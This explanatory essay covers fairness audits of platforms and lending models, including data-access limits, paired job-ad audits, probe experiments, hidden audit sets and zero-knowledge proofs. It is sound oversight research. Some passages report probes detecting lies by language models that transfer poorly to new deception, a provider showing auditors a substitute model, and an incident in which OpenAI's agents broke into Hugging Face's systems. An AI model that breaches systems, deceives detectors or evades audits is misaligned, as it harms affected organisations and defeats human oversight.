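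Some of the data arrive late. TikTok's view and follower counts can lag by up to ten days. Stories and live broadcasts never appear at all, because they are gone before the interface would include them. There are also caps on volume:

| | Meta | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 per week | 1,000 per day |
| Records | 500,000 per week | 100,000 per day |

These caps are generous for an auditor who can retrieve posts in bulk, but looking up posts one at a time is much slower. Looking up 9,600 posts, the number needed for a margin of 0.02, would take about ten days at TikTok and almost ten weeks at Meta. Meta's interface also uses its own post identifiers, so Bekavac and Mayer had to match posts by other means and check ambiguous cases by hand. Any auditor comparing the interface with users' records has to do the same.

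In a survey by Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (*Post-Post-API Age*, 2025), which received 180 responses, most researchers who had applied for data under the Act had either been turned down or heard nothing. In 19 interviews, held between October 2024 and February 2025, researchers described rejections without adequate reasons and interfaces that were hard to use. The respondents were volunteers, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. According to platforms' own figures, reported by Snurblog, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

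Platform data is expensive. X ended free access in 2023 and charged up to $5,000 a month for a million posts. Reddit charged $0.24 per thousand requests, or about $12,000 a year for a project that makes 50 million. These prices come from *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), a study of 19 large services using evidence up to the end of 2024. Burnat and Davidson found that commercial partners kept extensive access while researchers lost theirs. They also list eight occasions on which a platform restricted access within six months of introducing an AI feature, and see a connection between the two. The timing is weak evidence for this, because a company that constantly introduces AI features will have introduced one shortly before almost any restriction.

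### Auditing job advertisements without individual answers

Anyone can buy an advertisement, and platforms tell buyers how many people saw it and, in broad terms, who they were. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, used these reports to audit Facebook and LinkedIn. They saw only totals for each advertisement, so they never learned how either platform would treat a particular person.

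The total numbers of men and women who saw an advertisement are hard to interpret on their own. If a job advertisement for drivers reaches mostly men, the platform may be favouring men, or more of the men in the audience may have the right licence. The cause matters in US law, which lets advertisers select people by qualification but not by sex.

The researchers separated the two explanations by running job advertisements in pairs. Both advertisements in a pair offered the same kind of job with similar requirements, and ran at the same time with the same target audience and budget. The employers differed, and one already had a larger share of women in that job. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, whose drivers were nearly all men, and Instacart, which had many women drivers. Other pairs were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer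 and a jeweller.

Whatever share of the audience is qualified to deliver pizza is also qualified to deliver groceries. If the platform chose people only by qualification, both advertisements should reach about the same share of women. The test statistic is the difference

*D* = *s*₁ − *s*₂

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of women among the people each advertisement reached. Suppose each reaches 3,000 people, of whom 52% are women for one employer and 45% for the other. (These figures are invented.) The difference is 0.07 with a 95% margin of 0.025, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

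Running both advertisements at the same time also rules out other explanations. Women may be online less at certain hours, or cost more to reach because other advertisers are bidding for their attention, but these factors should affect both advertisements in much the same way.

LinkedIn didn't report how many women an advertisement reached, so the researchers inferred it from location. They used North Carolina's voter records, which include sex, to build audiences with women from some parts of the state and men from others. They could then work out the split between women and men from LinkedIn's report by location. They also swapped the locations to check that geography was not causing the result.

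On Facebook, the audit found differences in job advertisement delivery that followed the employers' existing workforces and that qualifications could not explain. It found no such differences on LinkedIn, but this does not show that LinkedIn delivered the advertisements fairly, because an audit of this size could have missed a small difference.

The method detects unequal treatment of two equivalent jobs, so it can also miss a bias that affects both equally. If a platform showed both driving jobs to an audience that was only 30% women, *D* would be zero.

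The researchers also could not attribute the Facebook result to a particular cause. The platform may have predicted, perhaps correctly, that women would click on one employer's advertisement more often, or it may have learned from older data in which men and women saw different jobs. Both would produce the same totals. To tell them apart, an auditor would need internal data, such as the platform's prediction for each person and how much that prediction counted in deciding who saw the advertisement. The finding is still useful to a regulator because the effect on people looking for work is the same whatever the cause.

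The design provides quite strong evidence about the system that users encounter, because the researchers bought ordinary advertisements that the platform delivered to real users, with no separate audit interface involved. However, the researchers had to trust the platform's delivery reports.

### How much model access improves an audit

An auditor negotiating with a platform might ask for more queries or for a view of the model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what each would add. They trained thousands of small classifiers to stand in for the platform's model, then trained a second kind of neural network, the probe, to stand in for the auditor.

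They varied data, computing power and access. They measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the size of the probe. Access started with only the yes-or-no decision, then added the logit, and then the hidden layers, which are the intermediate calculations between the input and the logit, starting with the layer nearest the output.

To train and test a probe that estimates the parity gap, they trained 1,650 classifiers, each on its own artificial data with five input features, one of which was the protected attribute. They rewarded some classifiers for having a large parity gap and penalised others for it, so that the gaps varied widely. The probe learned from 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps it was given, then estimated the gaps of others it had not seen. It got between 4 and 100 queries per estimate, half from each group.

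Sending more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 or more parameters. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the decisions alone were enough for a fairly accurate estimate.

This is expected, because the parity gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The auditor already has the model's decisions, and the hidden layers show how the model reached them. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found a larger benefit from logits in sequential tests, but they measured the gap in the logits themselves, a different quantity.

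The experiment covers only very small audits. When approval rates are near one half, comparing them using 50 answers from each group gives a typical error of about 0.08. With thousands of answers that error becomes small, and access to internals would presumably add even less. The probe was also trained on more than a thousand similar models with known gaps, an advantage that no auditor of a real lender has.

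The second task, spotting false answers, used 1,500 classifiers of the same general kind. The platform sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose the nearest input with the opposite decision and a logit of similar size, so the false answer looked plausible. The probe received one query and one answer at a time and classified the answer as real or false.

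Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Random guessing scores 0.50. With decisions alone, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or how many queries it was trained on. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, access to the logit added 0.08 to the AUC, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. They suggest that this layer carries information about the input that later layers have lost.

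| Resource | Estimating the gap: reduction in average error | Spotting false answers |
|---|---|---|
| More queries | 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | No help with decisions alone; otherwise helpful up to about 100 per model |
| Larger probe | 0.02 to 0.10 | Little help beyond the smallest sizes |
| More access | 0.01 to 0.03 | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |

An average AUC of 0.69 is far from reliable detection. If the probe's suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width for honest and false answers, an auditor who accepts a 5% chance of flagging an honest answer would catch about 17% of the false ones. If a lender had altered 4% of its answers, about seven in eight flags would be wrong. The best combinations of resources scored above the average, but those results are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of 64 runs by its score on the test data.

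The failure of decisions alone also depends on the experiment's design. Each classifier was trained on different random data, so there was no basis for expecting one answer rather than the other. An auditor of a real lender knows that people with high incomes and clean records usually get loans. Private labelled cases and applicants' letters can expose false answers using decisions alone, because they give the auditor something to compare the decisions with. The experiment shows that a single decision is uninformative without such a comparison.

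A more serious limit is that Goyal and colleagues tested only one kind of false answer, in which the platform substitutes another input. The internals then belong to the wrong applicant, and a probe can learn to detect the mismatch with the query. A lender could instead show auditors a different model from the one it uses on applicants. The shown model's internals would fit every query, so the probe would find no mismatch, however deep the auditor's access.

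**Detecting lies by language models.** In the third task, probes judged whether replies from four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, were lies. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and access to layers further from the output added 0.01 or less. With one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, the probes reached an AUC of 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. But with all the data and full access, the AUC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds, which suggests that a detector can transfer badly to new kinds of deception. More data and more access sometimes made transfer worse, perhaps because the probes had learned features specific to the training lies.

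### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send queries may miss failures that their queries don't trigger, and have trouble explaining the ones they find. With white-box access, to a model's weights and internal calculations, auditors can search for failures more efficiently and study how they arise. The paper also argues for what it calls outside-the-box access, to such things as training data, code, documentation and details of how the company uses the model.

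Goyal and colleagues' results weaken this argument, without refuting it, for an auditor who wants to know only the size of the parity gap on a known population. That auditor has little use for hidden layers and should ask for more queries. Casper and colleagues were mainly concerned with broader audits, in which the auditor doesn't know in advance what kind of failure to look for. A fairness auditor is in that position when looking for a small subgroup that the lender treats badly, or when trying to find out which component causes a gap.

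The experiment also leaves out the most useful form of white-box access, a working copy of the whole model. Goyal and colleagues revealed the internals only for the inputs that the auditor had queried. With a copy, an auditor could run the model on any number of applications without the lender seeing which ones, and could measure the gap on any population. The auditor would also know what type of model the lender used, and could judge how far a similar model adopted after the audit might depart from it.

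Even with a copy of the model, an auditor couldn't confirm that the lender uses that model on applicants. The most useful access for checking this is probably to records of what the lender's system did, such as which version of the model was behind each decision. Goyal and colleagues list deployment logs and documentation among the resources their method could cover in future. Because the lender writes its own logs, though, the auditor would have to compare a sample of them with the letters applicants received.

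Companies have reasons to resist deeper access, since they regard their models as trade secrets and their records contain personal data. Goyal and colleagues point out that even query access can let outsiders infer properties of a model, extract some of its training data or train a cheaper imitation. Platforms also objected to the EU's rules on internal data, arguing that researchers would handle sensitive data carelessly. Bruns notes that the same platforms regularly sell such data. This makes privacy a less convincing reason to refuse everyone access, though the data is still sensitive.

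One compromise is to give a few auditors deep access on the company's premises, but this often makes them less independent. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. This was a security investigation, but a lender could put the same conditions on a fairness audit. An outsider with forty decision letters and no agreement with the lender would see much less of the system but would be free to publish everything they found.

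Goyal and colleagues propose that regulators specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. For the lender, this would mean a large number of queries to measure the gap, and a different kind of evidence that the answers come from the model in use. The lender could supply some of that evidence without revealing the model's weights, for example through cryptographic proofs, but only if it agrees to take part.

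## Audit protocols that need the platform's cooperation

A lender that wants to keep its model secret can still give an auditor better evidence than the model's answers alone. It can answer a large pool of applications without knowing which ones the auditor will use, or prove mathematically that the hidden model meets a fairness criterion. Either way, the lender has to run extra software, so the auditor needs the lender's consent or a regulator's order.

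### Hiding the audit set

In an ordinary audit, the lender sees every application that counts towards the verdict. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol called R²esPIR that hides the audit set inside a larger pool:

1. The auditor and the lender agree on a pool of applications that resembles the lender's real applicants. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
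2. The lender runs its model on the whole pool and stores the answers in a table.
3. The lender sends the auditor a short digest of the table. This commits the lender to its answers, because a changed table would no longer match the digest.
4. The auditor picks an audit set at random from the pool and retrieves the answers without the lender learning which ones.
5. The auditor computes the parity gap on the audit set and compares it with the tolerance.

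The fourth step relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in a database without revealing which one. The auditor writes a list with a 1 for the column they want and a 0 for every other column, then encrypts it. The lender cannot tell the encrypted ones from the encrypted zeros. It multiplies its table by the encrypted list without decrypting it. The zeros cancel the other columns, so the result is an encrypted copy of the column the auditor wanted, which only the auditor can decrypt.

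Retrieval takes little computation. Each retrieval took about a millisecond with a 128 KiB table, which holds about a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds with an 8 GiB table. The lender could instead run its model on encrypted applications, which would remove the need for a shared pool but take far more computation.

The auditor is supposed to learn only the answers in the audit set, so that the protocol reveals no more about the model than an ordinary audit of the same size. But each reply contains a whole column of the table, so the auditor could probably also read answers outside the audit set.

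### Known-answer checks

The digest prevents the lender from changing its answers after committing to them, but not from altering them beforehand. To detect such alterations, the auditor can include some applications for which they already know the model's real decision and check whether the lender's answers match.

Suppose the lender has altered *m* of *n* answers and the auditor has *k* checks. Let *q* be the probability that the lender doesn't recognise a given check, since it would answer truthfully if it did. Each check then has a probability of *qm*/*n* of exposing an alteration, and the probability that at least one does is

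P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

In an audit of 200 women and 200 men, each altered answer moves one group's approval rate by half a percentage point. A lender whose gap is one point above the tolerance can therefore pass by altering two answers. With *q* = 0.8, the auditor detects this about 2% of the time with five checks and about 18% of the time with 50.

Larger gaps are easier to catch. A lender with a gap of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.05 has to alter 30 of the 400 answers. Five checks detect this 27% of the time, and 20 detect it 71%.

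To hide an excess gap, a lender needs at least as many alterations as the gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group. If only 40 of the 400 applications came from men, six alterations could hide the same 15 points, and five checks would detect them only 6% of the time. An auditor should therefore include equal numbers of women and men where possible.

Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the known answers from crowd workers or from the platform's public interface. For lending, only the second kind of source fits the formula. Crowd workers can judge what the right decision would be, but an honest platform's model sometimes makes mistakes, so a mismatch with their judgement is weaker evidence, as with private priors. Applicants' decision letters record the model's own decisions, which can serve as known answers if the model hasn't changed since. The auditor should also fill the rest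 of the audit set with real applications so that the checks don't stand out.

### How much hiding adds

Godinot and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on data about credit card clients, criminal defendants and social media posts. In each case, the audit set was half the pool, and the tolerance was half the model's parity gap. They then calculated how many answers a platform would alter and put the numbers into the detection formula. The table shows the results for 50 known-answer checks.

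| Data and groups | Gap | Answers altered, ordinary audit | Answers altered, hidden audit set | Detected, ordinary audit | Detected, hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card clients, sex | 0.028 | 0.56% | 1.13% | 20% | 36% |
| Credit card clients, education | 0.044 | 0.40% | 0.79% | 15% | 27% |
| Credit card clients, marriage | 0.009 | 0.21% | 0.41% | 8% | 15% |
| Credit card clients, age | 0.027 | 0.50% | 0.99% | 18% | 33% |
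| Defendants, sex | 0.148 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 44% | 68% |
| Defendants, race | 0.164 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 68% | 90% |
| Social media posts, language | 0.008 | 0.04% | 0.07% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

In most rows, the detection rate is nearly twice as high when the audit set is hidden, because of an assumption about the platform. In the ordinary audit, the platform removes half of its gap, which is just enough to pass. With a hidden audit set, Godinot and colleagues assume in all seven rows that it removes the whole gap, so it alters about twice the share of answers.

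They make this assumption because a random audit set can have a larger gap than the pool it comes from. A platform that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to bring the gap in the pool some way below the tolerance. They prove that the platform passes with a probability of at least 1 − *f* if the gap in the pool is no larger than

tolerance − √(2 ln(4/*f*) / *n*ₘᵢₙ)

where *n*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group in the audit set. For a passing probability of 80%, the square root is larger than the tolerance in every row of the table. The formula then asks for a gap below zero, so the researchers use a gap of exactly zero instead.

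The theorem gives a number of altered answers that is enough for the platform to pass. Godinot and colleagues present this number as a minimum, but the theorem doesn't show that fewer would fail. For the defendants grouped by race, the theorem's safety margin is 0.11, while a direct calculation of the sampling error, with approval rates near one half, gives about 0.017. With the smaller margin, the platform would alter about 3.4% of the answers and the auditor would detect it about 75% of the time, compared with 68% in the ordinary audit and the 90% in the table.

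Apart from this margin, a lender alters the same share of answers in both kinds of audit if the groups make up the same shares of the pool and the audit set. The lender with a gap of 0.2 alters 30 of 400 answers in an ordinary audit, or 150 of 2,000 in a pool. Both are 7.5%, and the detection formula depends only on the share. The auditor could also ask openly for all 2,000 answers. The lender would have to alter just as many, and the auditor would get a more precise estimate of the gap. For a lender, then, the main benefit of hiding the audit set is that the lender can reveal less about its model by giving the auditor fewer answers.

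Hiding an audit's queries is more valuable when the platform can't change its answers without changing what users get. Meta knew what Japanese regulators searched for, so it could delete the scam advertisements they would have found. If the regulators had been able to hide their searches, Meta would have had to remove scams much more widely to achieve the same effect.

Godinot and colleagues describe the protocol as a proof of concept. They note that it offers little protection when one group is small, as in the last row of the table, where the smaller group is 8% of the pool. One improvement they suggest is to have the platform commit to its answers for the smaller group first. The platform could then alter only its answers for the larger group, where each change moves the gap less.

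### Proving fairness without revealing the model

Known-answer checks detect alterations only by chance. A zero-knowledge proof can instead show that a calculation on a secret model was correct. It has three parts:

- **The commitment.** The lender combines its model's weights with a random number, runs them through a cryptographic function and publishes the short result. Nobody can work out the weights from it, and the lender can't find a different model that gives the same result. This is like handing over the model in a sealed envelope.
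- **The statement.** This is a precise public claim about the model in the envelope, for example that its parity gap on a certain list of 10,000 applications is at most 0.05.
- **The proof.** The lender computes it from the weights, and the auditor checks it without seeing them. If the statement is true, an honest lender can always convince the auditor. If it is false, the lender has only a negligible chance of doing so. The auditor learns nothing else about the weights.

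An auditor can check a calculation without seeing its inputs or repeating it. Many proof systems make this possible by turning the calculation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree three can agree at no more than three points, so if the auditor picks a point at random from about 2⁶⁴ possible values, a false equation will almost certainly fail there. The auditor needs to check only a few such points. The lender uses further cryptography to hide the weights while showing that the values it gives at those points match the commitment.

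*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) uses such proofs to certify a model before a company puts it into service. The protocol also uses coin tossing, in which two parties produce random numbers that neither can control, so that neither can manipulate the test data. The researchers tested it on decision trees, neural networks and XGBoost, a popular kind of gradient-boosted trees. With 100 trees and test data on 10,000 people, the proof took 42 seconds to generate and 2 seconds to check. If the data are split equally between two groups, 10,000 people are just enough to measure the gap between them with a margin of 0.02.

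Fairness is harder to prove for large neural networks, because a direct proof has to cover the network's calculation for every person in the test data. In *FAIRZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoid this by calculating a fairness score from the network's weights and some statistics about the population. They ran their system on a single processor core of a laptop.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
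|---|---|---|---|
| AudiFair | 100 trees, data on 10,000 people | 42 seconds | 2 seconds |
| FairZK | Network with 808,000 parameters | 3.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| FairZK | Network with 25 million parameters | 51 seconds | 3 seconds |
| FairZK | Network with 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | 16 seconds |

Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier paper's estimate that proving every decision separately would take 6,227 days for a network about the size of the one in the last row. The two systems' times aren't directly comparable because the systems prove different things.

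### What the FairZK score means

The FairZK score is an upper limit on the gap between two groups. For a logistic regression, which adds up weighted entries from the form and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1, the limit is

gap ≤ ¼ |Σ *wᵢdᵢ*| + ½ Σ |*wᵢ*| *rᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of entry *i*, *dᵢ* is the difference between the two groups' averages for that entry, and *rᵢ* is the furthest that any applicant lies from their own group's average. The lender can get *dᵢ* and *rᵢ* from public statistics, such as census figures, so nobody has to agree on a list of test cases.

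The limit is too loose to show that a model is fair. Suppose women and men have the same distribution of incomes, and income is the only entry on the form. The true gap is then zero, but if the weight is 4 and the furthest applicant is 1 unit from the average, the formula gives a limit of 2. No parity gap can exceed 1, so the auditor learns nothing about the size of the gap from a limit of 2.

This also happened in tests on three datasets, where every score was above 1. Scores ranged from 1.17 to 11.74 for logistic regressions and from about 10 to about 2,022 for neural networks. The limits for networks are looser because the method bounds the difference between groups layer by layer, and the slack adds up across layers.

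Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the score to compare models with the same architecture. The scores ranked models correctly within each dataset and model type, but not across datasets. A network with a gap of 0.014 on German credit data scored 301, while one with a gap of 0.138 on census data scored 98. A regulator therefore could not set a single pass mark for all lenders. In addition, the limit applies to the gap in the model's average scores, not the gap in its decisions.

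FairZK's speed therefore comes from proving a much weaker statement. A regulator that wants a proof about the size of the parity gap would currently do better with a smaller model and direct proofs of that model's decisions.

Even direct proofs remain impractical for routine use with large language models, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes on graphics processors to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving 9,600 answers one after another would take 100 days.

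### Letting the platform do most of the evaluation

Judging a model's answer sometimes takes much more work than getting it. For example, checking whether a social network wrongly removes one group's posts more often may require people to read thousands of posts. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the platform can do most of this work without the auditor having to trust it.

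Suppose the platform has evaluated 1,000 posts and reports that 100 of the removals were wrong. The auditor checks the total as follows:

1. The auditor secretly picks one of the 1,000 posts at random.
2. The platform splits the list into two halves and states how many wrong removals each half contains. The two numbers must add up to the reported total.
3. The auditor tells the platform which half contains the chosen post, and the platform splits that half in the same way.
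4. After about ten splits, only the chosen post is left, and the platform has committed itself to an answer about it. The auditor evaluates that post and compares the results.

If the true number is 120, the platform's total is off by 20, or 2% of the 1,000 posts. However the platform divides this error between the halves, each run has at least a 2% chance of exposing it. About 150 runs give a 95% chance of detection, so the auditor evaluates at most 150 posts instead of 1,000.

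Let *g* be the difference between the largest error the auditor accepts and the smallest one they want to catch. Without the platform's help, the number of evaluations the auditor must do grows with 1/*g*². With help, it grows only with 1/*g*, although the platform still has to do about 1/*g*² evaluations. A version of the protocol also works when people disagree about whether a removal was wrong, as long as the average disagreement is less than half of *g*.

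To check demographic parity between two groups, the auditor verifies what share of all applicants belong to each group and what share both belong to it and are approved. Dividing the second share by the first gives the group's approval rate. If men make up 10% of applicants and approved men make up 4%, the men's approval rate is 40%. An error of one percentage point in the 4% would change that rate by ten points, so small groups need much stricter checks.

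The platform's help saves little work in an audit of the lender, because reading a yes-or-no decision takes no expert judgement. Most of the auditor's work is collecting realistic applications, and Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor generally needs at least on the order of 1/*g*² fresh real cases, however much the platform helps. If the applications are artificial and come from an agreed generator, the auditor needs to generate only the few they check. A public random number, such as a lottery result, can determine the whole set. The platform then evaluates the set once, and any number of auditors can check the results.

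These protocols assume that the auditor's own queries reach the served model and that it stays fixed.

### Which model the proof covers

A zero-knowledge proof has a similar limit because it ties a fairness claim only to the committed model, and the lender could use another model for its applicants. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem to a later step, in which the lender must send a second proof with every decision so that the applicant can check that the decision came from the committed model. If the second proof is valid, it gives the applicant much stronger evidence than a letter alone, but they would need software to check it.

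*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) presents OATH, a system in which an auditor receives commitments to the queries the platform has answered for its clients and chooses which answers to demand proofs for. According to Zhang and colleagues, this reduces the number of proofs from a million to 7,600. OATH also measures fairness on the queries clients send while the model is in service, so the result doesn't depend only on a fixed test set.

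The commitment also has to include everything that affects the decision. If the lender commits to its statistical model but applies the rule against recent bankruptcies separately, a proof about the model won't reveal a gap that the rule causes. A lender that updates its model needs a new commitment and a new proof.

### Whether the test data are fresh and representative

A mathematically valid proof can still mislead if the test data are unsuitable. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that if a provider knows the test data in advance, many published schemes can certify a model that behaves very differently on new data.

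The proposed remedy is to run the audit in a fixed order. The provider first commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh test cases at random, and the provider finally proves how the committed model performs on them. The test cases are then as new to the model as next month's applicants would be.

Luck and colleagues also calculate how many cases this takes. Suppose a regulator allows an error rate of 20%, and the auditor draws 10,000 cases and passes the lender if its model gets at most 22% wrong. A model that meets the regulator's limit then fails at most once in 1,000 audits, and a model with a true error rate above 24% passes at most once in 1,000. With 40,000 cases, the 22% and 24% thresholds fall to 21% and 22%. They give a similar analysis for demographic parity.

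The auditor can't safely reuse the cases once the provider has seen them, because the provider might build its next model around them. The auditor therefore needs fresh data for each new certificate, which makes regular audits more expensive.

Fresh cases must also come from the right population. If the auditor uses artificial applications, the result applies to the people the generator produces. Suppose men make up 10% of the generated applicants, and the generated population differs from the real one only in that 2% of all applicants are approved men instead of refused men. The men's approval rate is then off by 20 percentage points. Couteau and colleagues warn that their protocols do not measure how closely a generator matches the real population. In the *P2NIA* scheme of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the platform instead releases artificial or deliberately altered records to protect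 its users' privacy, but the auditor has to trust the platform to produce them honestly.

### Whether the criterion is the right one

Someone still has to choose the fairness criterion before the lender can prove anything about it. A proof that the parity gap is zero doesn't show whether the lender approves the people who would repay. A proof of equal opportunity would address that, but it requires reliable repayment records because the cryptography can't correct wrong labels.

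Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that technical verification of AI systems can lead to misplaced trust, because dishonest companies can exploit the gaps between what a process verifies and what people think it verifies. A regulator can reduce that risk by requiring the certificate to name the fairness criterion, the population the test data represents and every component the commitment covers. A borrower who reads that a lender's model is "certified fair" could then see that the certificate covers only approval rates for women and men, not, for instance, the interest rates they pay.
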